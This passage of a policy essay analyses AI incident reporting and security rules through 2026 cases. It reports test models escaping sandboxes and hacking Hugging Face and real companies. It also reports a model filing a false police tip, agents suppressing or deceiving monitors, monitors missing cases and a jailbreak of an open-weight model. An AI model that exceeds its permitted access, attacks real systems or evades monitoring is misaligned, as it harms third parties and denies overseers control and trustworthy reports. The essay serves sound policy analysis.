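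OpenAI's July statement said its security team had discovered the activity, but did not say when, or how long the models had been outside their test environment. Arnold and Llerena had listed the time between breach and detection as a missing fact. A partial answer came months later, when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the models left the test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

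The 30 hours change what other developers should learn from the breach, because they show that nobody was watching the test closely enough. The July statement read mostly as an account of a very capable escape, for which the remedy is a stronger sandbox. Better monitoring would also help, and it is cheaper than a perfect sandbox.

Arnold and Llerena also asked whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins before the attack, with an unauthorised message board that emerged and came back after a wipe. Readers in July could not have known about the message board.

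### Why the law arguably did not require a report

Only California's reporting rule was in force at the time, but New York and Illinois use the same trigger, so the result would have been the same there.

Three of the four categories clearly don't apply because they require actual harm. There were no reports that anyone had taken or altered model weights. The financial loss was limited and the breach injured nobody, so it fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its models, but under the state laws that counts only if someone is hurt.

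The remaining category is deception, which Arnold and Llerena break into three conditions. The models must have used deceptive techniques against their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. They got around OpenAI's restrictions and solved a test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But they may only have used every available means to solve the task, and the July statements did not reveal whether they had tried to hide anything.

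The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition, because the test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not deception of OpenAI or attacks on a real company.

The last condition, that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking makes a model's actions more consequential, but note that most improvements in capability do the same. They also consider a breach with no injuries to be far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage described in the statute.

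A prosecutor could argue against the narrow reading. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the Hugging Face breach was a small attack of that kind. Two of OpenAI's statements would also help the prosecutor in court. The company wrote that the incident implied that hacking abilities measured in tests do apply in the real world, and it later called the attack a "warning shot", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the developer makes the first decision about whether to report, and California officials sided with the narrow reading at a hearing in August.

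If the law had applied, it would have added little, because it requires only a short statement with much less information than OpenAI gave the public on 21 July.

The two federal reporting bills would do better here. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because it applies even when no one is hurt. The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have required one too, if the Secretary of Commerce had already designated the model.

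The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied, because it excludes internal models such as the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers, but OpenAI was running it internally with reduced safeguards, and lawyers could argue over whether that was the same system. An off switch alone also wouldn't have helped much, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped the test at any point in those 30 hours if an alarm had gone off.

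### California's lawsuit

California has since sued OpenAI under much older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and that the breach was one of at least 80 incidents. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

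The state had trouble getting information. It opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to the CyberScoop report cited in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

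If California's reporting rule had also covered loss of control without injury, the state would probably have received a short report on many of these 80 incidents as they happened, though it would still have needed a subpoena to get the details.

The lawsuit may also reopen the question of whether the deception category applied. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If a model did that during ordinary work, the first two conditions would be fairly easy to meet, and the only dispute would be about catastrophic risk.

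### What Anthropic found in its own tests

Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company went through 141,006 test runs, stopped all its hacking tests on the first day, and had found three incidents by the second. It contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents found by then dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling transcripts for METR.

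In all four, the instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything to get online.

The three incidents in the July report went differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. It attacked the real one in four separate runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning identified the company as real, but the attack went on.
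- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped piece of software on a public website. Fifteen real computers ran it in about an hour, and the model used what it collected from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into a company's systems but stopped when its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic found the third case somewhat reassuring. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models do not behave as their developer intends. Two months later, it retracted much of this in an alignment assessment, admitting that it had relied too heavily on the beliefs the models stated in their written reasoning.

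To check, researchers restarted the models from particular points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when given clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The unreleased model usually continued its attack when researchers reran it, so its good behaviour the first time may have been luck. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

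This is a good argument for requiring follow-up reports, which the state laws leave optional. A state official who received Anthropic's account in July would have gotten the wrong explanation, even though Anthropic gave it in good faith.

A security rule could have prevented all four incidents by requiring someone to check, before each test, whether the test machine could reach the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended.

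The same rule would have been less reliable at OpenAI, whose test machines were already cut off except for the route for installing software. A rule that banned every connection would have closed the route that the models used. But OpenAI's set-up might have satisfied a looser rule that required "isolation", and the breach could have happened anyway.

Some tests also need internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its hacking tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An isolation rule would need an exception for such tests, and the exception would need its own safeguard, such as live monitoring that can stop the test.

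Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic checked whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another type, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and the harm as not real. Developers could use either type to comply with a law that required only "monitoring". It would be better to require them to replay known incidents through their monitors and show that the monitors detect them.

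### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its form for tips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The model wrote that it remembered someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The site marked the submission as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

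The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing sample content and saw no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, in a statement quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

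Nearly all of this delay was in detection. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October, nine days after that. A rule that gave it 72 hours from discovery would have brought the warning forward to 1 October, saving six days out of 81. A rule that required developers to review their models' activity on outside websites within a week could have saved more than two months. (No state law would have required a report at all, since nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived Anthropic.)

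The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic published on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In one, a model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another, a model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool and used a flaw in the site to run commands on its server. In a third, during a researcher's ordinary use, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

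Rules are harder to write for these cases than for the hacking tests, because the models had internet access for legitimate reasons and much of what they did resembled normal browsing until the last step. Anthropic noted that many cases began with an unclear or impossible task. It now has measures that detect and block such behaviour, and in its tests they stopped every reported case. That result is encouraging, but Anthropic designed the measures after the cases occurred, so it already knew what they had to catch.

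| Case | Security rule that would probably have stopped it | What disclosure achieved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Live monitoring that can stop a test; isolation only if it allowed no connection at all | Led Anthropic to search its own records |
| Anthropic's four hacking tests | A check that test machines are offline | Told organisations about break-ins, at least two of which had missed them |
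| UK government test of Mythos 5 | Live monitoring, since testers had allowed internet access | Revealed a danger that isolation does not cover |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | A block on submitting forms to real websites | Let police find the tip and confirm that it had gone no further |
| Other government and university sites | Live blocking of unauthorised steps | Let the agencies check their own systems |

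### What disclosure caused

Some of what followed OpenAI's statement on 21 July would have happened anyway. The best evidence that the statement had an effect is Anthropic's review, which Anthropic said it began in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure had this effect because it was public. A confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services might never have reached Anthropic, and at least two organisations would then probably still not know that an AI model had broken into their systems.

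Hugging Face's disclosure probably contributed to OpenAI's. OpenAI had noticed unusual activity itself and might have come forward anyway, but staying silent would have been much riskier once Hugging Face had told the public and law enforcement.

It is harder to know what prompted the other companies to come forward. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the breach set off a wave of similar admissions, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions Meta as well as Anthropic. But some of the companies may already have been investigating. There are probably more cases. In Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an AI expert who spoke to Reuters suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or not disclosed.

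The breach influenced the bills in Congress less than their timing suggests. The AI Incident Reporting Act went to committee on 25 June, before the breach. Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's statement, which is very little time to write a bill, so the news may have affected its timing more than its contents. The clearest effect on legislation is a modest one, Representative Subramanyam's push to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act.

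OpenAI's own changes are the hardest to attribute to public disclosure, because any company whose models have just broken into another company has reason to fix its test environment, whether or not the public knows. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models for two weeks, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the breach and separate early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability as reasons for concern. The evidence about Astra could have justified a pause by itself.

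On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Publicity did not cause this pause either. The monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. In July, more than 30 hours passed between the models leaving the test environment and breaching Hugging Face. The two incidents differ in other ways, but the comparison is some of the best evidence that the new monitoring works.

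OpenAI has also tightened containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes frontier training without live internet access and continuous tests of whether models can get out. The company has built a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explained that if this system fails, every job loses access to its model. eWeek put the extra computing these measures require at 20% during development, and OpenAI acknowledged in July that its first round of controls would slow research.

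Public pressure played a more visible part in OpenAI's decision to give outsiders access. In September, after details of the breach had alarmed much of the field, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November gave access to four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

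That may turn out to be true, but publicity only led OpenAI to make a promise and could not force the company to keep it, whereas a legal duty to give assessors specified access could. OpenAI attributes the programme partly to its commitments under an agreement with the White House, so even here public pressure was not the only cause.

Disclosure also hurt OpenAI, since California's lawsuit is partly about conduct that the company described in its own reports. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, under a voluntary system, companies that offer information would face more scrutiny than those that don't. After seeing what happened to OpenAI, a developer that discovers a similar incident next year may not report it if there is no victim like Hugging Face to expose it. Compulsory reporting at least removes the advantage of staying silent.

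### Why new kinds of failure favour reporting

Suppose an official had set out to write a security rule for test environments in June 2026, a month before the breach. The obvious requirement was to keep the machines off the internet, which would have stopped Anthropic's four incidents and possibly not OpenAI's. It is much less likely that the official would have thought of the practices that Anthropic asked outside testers to adopt on 31 August, 41 days after OpenAI's disclosure. They include these:

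- Before the real test, have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it.
- Write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as descriptions ("You do not have internet access").

The last one matters, though it looks trivial, because a model told that its machine is offline may treat every real website as part of the simulation, as Anthropic's models often did. An official would think of this remedy only after seeing that failure or reading a report of it.

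The developers missed the problem too. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide push to improve its defences and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By its own account, the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. A regulator with fewer staff and less access would probably not have done better.

Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He has a point, since OpenAI had warned for years about cyberattacks by AI, and METR had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. A general duty to contain and monitor dangerous tests could have been in force by then, and would probably have prevented some of these incidents.

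But developers can foresee a danger without knowing which precautions work against it. OpenAI thought its test environment was highly isolated, and nobody knew about the flaw in its intermediary program. Anthropic learned that a model's reasoning could mislead a monitor only by testing the monitor on a real transcript. A general duty would have left developers to guess at these details, and they learn from reports when they have guessed wrong.

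OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a kind of security rule that does not need a complete list of dangers. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, but OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI. Developers can also only argue about failures they have thought of, so they would need reports of unexpected failures at other companies as much as a regulator would.

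The advantage of reporting shrinks as a failure becomes familiar. The second developer to report that someone left a test machine online teaches the others much less than the first, and a law could now require developers to check for this. The false police tip is a less familiar kind of failure. Nobody has a good general rule yet for what a model may do on a stranger's website, and writing one will probably take more reports of unusual cases.

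## Misuse by customers, stolen user data and shared weaknesses

When a customer uses a model to plan something harmful, the developer has a record of the plan. The people it would hurt usually have no connection with the developer and don't know about the plan, so a report may be their only warning. Reporting can therefore help more with misuse than with a theft of model weights, after which nobody knows whom to warn.

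### Dangerous biology research on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic published it on 10 September and knew of no other private company that had made such evidence public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

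In May, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant wanted to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and told government authorities and the other AI labs affected.

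The operator was back within days of the ban. The platform's developer also changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. One company's filter had moved the problem to others, which could block the requests only if they knew what to look for, so telling them was at least as useful as the ban.

Filters were more effective in a case involving bird flu. A researcher spent weeks planning experiments with Claude, but the filters on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had to use models from Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help.

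In two cases involving toxins, the filters let most of the work through by design, because the same research could lead to painkillers. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably tell what a scientist intends, and that developers should offer the most advanced biology abilities only to users they have checked. A security rule could require such checks, though the people in these cases were already using false or anonymous accounts.

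Anthropic did not publish the names of the institutions, countries, organisms or techniques. This seems right for a public document, because the people involved are working scientists, Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, and naming them could put them in danger. But an official with only the public version could not start an investigation from it.

### Warnings that outsiders can use

Warnings about propaganda and hacking help ordinary people more than warnings about a virus that might one day exist, because people can do more in response. On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign that had both used ChatGPT.

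The Russian operators ran a fake think tank called the Social Research Center, whose staff in Latin America apparently didn't know whom they were working for. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording about an imminent cut to the capital's water supply, and the government had to deny the claim (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). OpenAI rated the campaign's impact 5 on a six-point scale, the highest rating it has ever given.

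The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI did not name the outlets (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). NBC News then reported that one of them, Middle East Monitor, had run at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. The outlet later removed the authors' pages, according to Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT*.

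OpenAI also shared information about both campaigns with the relevant authorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. That helps the police and intelligence agencies, but the editors are the ones who can delete the articles. The most useful warning for them would be a private message listing the invented names.

A developer also sees only part of what its customers do. Some of OpenAI's evidence came from internal reports that the Russian operators had written with ChatGPT. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could falsely take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. A developer that passed on such claims unchecked would spread the operators' exaggerations, so a first report of misuse should separate what the developer saw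 from what the customer claimed.

Warnings about hacking can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that altered hotel guest Wi-Fi to infect guests' phones and computers. Security companies normally respond to such attacks by circulating descriptions of the malicious software so that everyone can block it. But this group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its tools and rebuild any that were caught until they went undetected. A description of the group's method, such as tampering with hotel Wi-Fi, stays useful for longer because the method is harder to change.

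### No law required these reports

Both disclosures were voluntary. SB 53, in the text kept by AGORA, requires a developer to report a catastrophic risk from help with biological weapons only once it has caused harm, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the five cases. The users deceived Anthropic about their identities and locations, but the law's deception category covers only deception by a model.

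The influence campaigns fall even further outside the law's scope, because propaganda is not a kind of model behaviour that can count as a catastrophic risk. In the EU, serious harm to fundamental rights can require a report, but it would be hard to prove that a recording or an article caused a specific harm of that kind.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, the House bill with the widest trigger, might have required a report on the biology cases if the Secretary of Commerce had designated the models. That report would have covered the models' ability to help with biological weapons. The bill's list doesn't include suspicious customers, so officials could have learned that Claude was good at virology without learning about the platform.

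Security duties reach a little further, because California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. A developer that promised in its framework to filter dangerous biology requests would break the law by switching the filters off, even if nobody misused the model.

A duty to report suspicious customers would need a narrow trigger. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in hostile countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Reporting every one would give officials a list made up mainly of innocent scientists. The number of reports would also be a problem. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, about 16 a week at one company for one kind of misuse. A sensible duty might cover cases where the developer's own investigators still see a serious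 danger after looking at the context.

The problem with leaving the choice to companies is that they decide whom to expose. Anthropic withheld the names of the biology researchers, but in the same document named Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese rivals that it accuses of copying its models. Each decision may be justified, but rival labs can't expect the same discretion as customers.

### Models that anyone can download

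All of this depends on the developer being able to see what customers do. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can remove the model's safeguards and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the usual word for models altered so that they no longer refuse requests, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

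These developers would have almost nothing to report under a duty to report misuse, but outsiders can send them evidence. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to drop its restrictions, and the model then produced information on bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had not heard back. A rule could at least require developers to read and answer such messages, though they could not take back copies people had already downloaded.

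Developers therefore have to take security measures before publication, mainly by testing what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. Publication also helps defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used a downloadable model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's models. In a letter in July, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, made a similar argument against banning such models.

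Open models also limit how much officials can demand of closed developers. If a reporting duty made customers afraid of those developers, some would switch to a model that nobody monitors. Innocent customers would lose little by switching, but officials would no longer learn about the customers who misuse models.

### Stolen user data

US state breach notification laws and the EU's data protection law, with its 72-hour reporting deadline, already apply to AI companies. The EU law covers any information about an identifiable person, but the state laws typically list the kinds of data they cover, such as Social Security numbers, bank details and passwords. If a chatbot conversation about a divorce leaked, the company might not have to notify the user in much of the United States.

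Anthropic's September report describes a case at Moonshot that tests both kinds of rule. Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and kept some of the exchanges to train its models. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One engineer's requests contained internal code and working login details belonging to several large Chinese companies. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of forwarding requests in the same way. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, but it also received the forwarded data.

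A prompt notice would have let the engineer change the logins. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. Notification laws work badly here because they are written for companies that lose data against their will. Moonshot had the information needed to warn customers, but it had a strong reason not to because it sent the data on purpose.

Usual security measures such as encryption and two-step logins would not have helped either, because they keep intruders out and this data left through the company's own systems. The relevant protection is a limit on where a company may send its customers' data and for what purpose. Anthropic thinks the forwarding probably broke privacy laws and the companies' terms of service.

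The rules suit an ordinary theft better. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a company's software suppliers and stole the company's keys to an AI service. They then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the suppliers had noticed the theft on the first day and told the company within 72 hours, the company could have cancelled the key on the fourth day, ending the misuse more than two weeks sooner. If the keys had expired every 24 hours, the thieves would have lost access within a day even if nobody had noticed the theft.

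The security measure works faster, which matters more now that criminals use AI too. In a related theft, the attackers took about 34 hours to collect login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A supplier that reported at the 72-hour deadline would have told its customers long after the attackers had collected the tokens, though the customers could still have replaced them before the attackers used them all.

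### Weaknesses that several companies share

AI developers rent space in the same data centres, install the same open-source tools and hire the same contractors, so a weakness in one of these can expose all of them. Security researchers usually deal with a shared weakness through coordinated disclosure:

1. Whoever finds the flaw tells the maker of the product privately.
2. The two agree on a date for publication, often about 90 days away, so that the maker can't ignore the problem.
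3. The maker writes a fix and releases it.
4. The finder or the maker publishes a description, which gives users a reason to install the fix and helps other makers avoid the same mistake.

Publishing details of a flaw before there is a fix would give attackers instructions and leave users with no defence. Publishing afterwards can also do harm. Anthropic describes criminals who race to exploit a flaw once a fix is out, before everyone has installed it. This is a good argument for pairing disclosure with a security rule that sets a deadline for installing important updates. One group also appeared to search through submissions to HackerOne, a service through which researchers report flaws to companies, for information about the companies it was attacking.

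Secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw. If an attacker had a 0.2% chance of finding it each day, the chance of finding it within 90 days would be about 17%. If better AI models raised the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance would be about 60%. As models get better at finding flaws, the usual 90 days of secrecy will probably become too long for software that its maker can fix quickly.

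### The cryptography findings

The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 are much harder to handle this way. The companies said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies also said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

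The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so software makers cannot fix them with a quick update. Every organisation that uses the older methods has to find and replace them with post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and is also meant to withstand quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to do this over several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. A 90-day limit starting from their statement on 5 December would expire on 5 March 2027, possibly before they had finished and almost certainly before most other organisations had.

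Waiting also carries a risk. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. Anything encrypted with a weak method today could become readable once someone discovers how to break that method. Senders need to know as early as possible that they should switch methods, but they don't need to know how the attack works.

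Officials took roughly this approach on 2 December. The NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up the change, and published guidance on which encryption methods to remove.

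This seems a good compromise, but outsiders have to take the urgency on trust. A hospital deciding whether to spend millions replacing its systems this year or in 2029 can't examine the evidence. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios on a similar concern, that governments and companies must warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers.

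The findings are also only as safe as the labs that hold them, and the assessments reported by Daily Sabah put neither lab above RAND's security level 3. A thief would want a working attack on widely used encryption at least as much as model weights, and a written method is far smaller and easier to steal. Responsible disclosure in this case therefore includes tighter security at the labs.

Some cryptographers think labs should keep looking for weaknesses. The joint statement cites Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The case for this is fairly strong, since two companies found weaknesses separately. Those separate discoveries also mean that nobody should count on such weaknesses staying secret for years.

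### What officials and the public each need

No law in force appears to have required the labs to report the cryptographic weaknesses, since nobody was hurt. The AI Incident Reporting Act might require it, because the bill covers model capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important systems. But congressional leaders would also be told of each report, which is reasonable for most incidents but risky for this one if they learn the method.

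Officials and the public need different information in the other cases as well.

| Incident | What officials need | What people at risk need | What the public can safely learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible weapons research | Names, institutions and techniques | For other AI developers, signs of the same users | The pattern, without names or techniques |
| Influence campaign | Account records and links to a foreign state | For editors, the invented names | The false claims and who probably spread them |
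| Stolen user data | The cause and the number of people affected | What the thief took and what to change | The cause, once the company has fixed it |
| Weakness with a quick fix | Full details, if many companies are exposed | For the maker, full details; for users, the update | Full details after users have had time to update |
| Weak cryptography | Enough detail to judge the urgency | Which methods to replace, and with what | The same, but not the method of attack |

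Current AI laws are weakest in the middle column. California's list of who may receive incident reports from officials leaves out the companies and people in danger, and the yearly summary would reach them far too late. Adding them to the list would be a small change, provided officials could send each recipient only the part of the report they need.

An authority that keeps a report secret also needs a reason to end the secrecy. The NSA, for example, spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries haven't fixed. In December it pushed for the fix instead. A law shouldn't rely on agencies always doing this, and could require officials to reconsider at fixed intervals whether secrecy still protects more people than it endangers.

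## Which rule should come first, and how the two affect each other

Different incidents call for different rules, but a legislature may at first have the votes or the staff for only one. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a similar choice, in which a government can either require companies to take precautions before an accident or make them pay for the harm afterwards, relying on the threat of payment to keep them careful.

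### When paying afterwards is enough

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to prevent it, and usually knows better than an official which precautions are worth their cost. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether liability is enough or the government should set safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

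Developers know their own systems far better than any regulator does, which is a reason to let them choose their own precautions. The main exception is protection against foreign intelligence services, because government agencies may know more about those services' methods than developers do.

Developers' limited ability to pay for damage is a reason to favour safety rules. Suppose a developer could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, and an accident with its model could cause $100 billion in damage. A precaution that cost $30 million a year and lowered the yearly chance of the accident by a tenth of a percentage point would save society an average of $100 million a year. It would save the developer only $10 million a year, so the developer would skip it.

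Victims may not sue because they don't know whom to sue. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose models had attacked it. An incident report can reveal who was responsible, but current American rules send reports to officials, not victims, so they do little to help victims sue.

Inspecting every frontier lab would cost little compared with the harm the labs could do, because there are roughly five at present, by the Institute for Security and Technology's count. A regulator would still have to pay its inspectors every year, whereas lawsuits cost nothing until someone gets hurt.

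On balance, these conditions favour safety rules for frontier AI. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argues for combining safety regulation with liability, because regulators lack information and lawsuits miss some of the harm. A single standard is too strict for companies whose accidents would be small and too lenient for companies whose accidents would be large. The threat of a lawsuit gives the more dangerous companies a reason to do more than the standard requires.

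Shavell's list does not include whether the harm can be undone. If a developer were certain to pay in full, it would owe more for permanent harm and would plan for that. Permanence matters more for reporting, because a report can do little about harm that nobody can undo.

### Why a minimum standard helps even when victims can sue

Under the usual rule of negligence, a company has to pay only if a court decides that it took too little care. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied what happens when the company can't predict how much care a court will demand. Society wants the company to choose the level of care *x* that minimises

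*C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*),

where *C* is the cost of care and *A* is the expected cost of accidents. The company instead minimises

*C*(*x*) + *R*(*x*) × *A*(*x*),

where *R* is the chance that a court finds its care inadequate. More care therefore helps the company in two ways. It reduces the cost of accidents, and it makes a court less likely to blame the company for those that still happen.

Suppose a safeguard would cut the average cost of accidents from $30 million a year to $20 million. The safeguard costs $6 million, so it is worth buying. But if nobody knows what courts will demand, the company might put its chance of being held liable at 50% with or without it. The safeguard would then lower the company's expected payments by only $5 million, from $15 million to $10 million, so the company wouldn't buy it.

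Now suppose the law is clearer, and having the safeguard would lower the chance of blame from 50% to 10%. The company's expected payments would fall from $15 million to $2 million, so it would pay up to $13 million for a safeguard that prevents only $10 million of harm.

People therefore take too little care when the law is very uncertain, and can take too much when it is fairly clear. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a field where nobody yet knew how much care was right. Frontier AI is in a similar position today, since no court has ruled on how carefully a developer must isolate its test machines.

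A minimum safety standard can correct the shortfall. The surprising part of the result is that the standard should be lower than it would be if nobody could sue, because the threat of lawsuits supplies the rest of the incentive. The exception is a company with no chance of losing a lawsuit, for which the standard has to do all the work. (Ewerhart and Schmitz later showed that the argument needed one more mild assumption, according to Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*.)

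For AI, this supports starting with a modest list of required measures where victims can realistically sue. That approach suits theft of model weights poorly, because the harm may come years later and victims may never connect it to the theft. A minimum standard for protecting weights should therefore be close to the full level of security lawmakers want.

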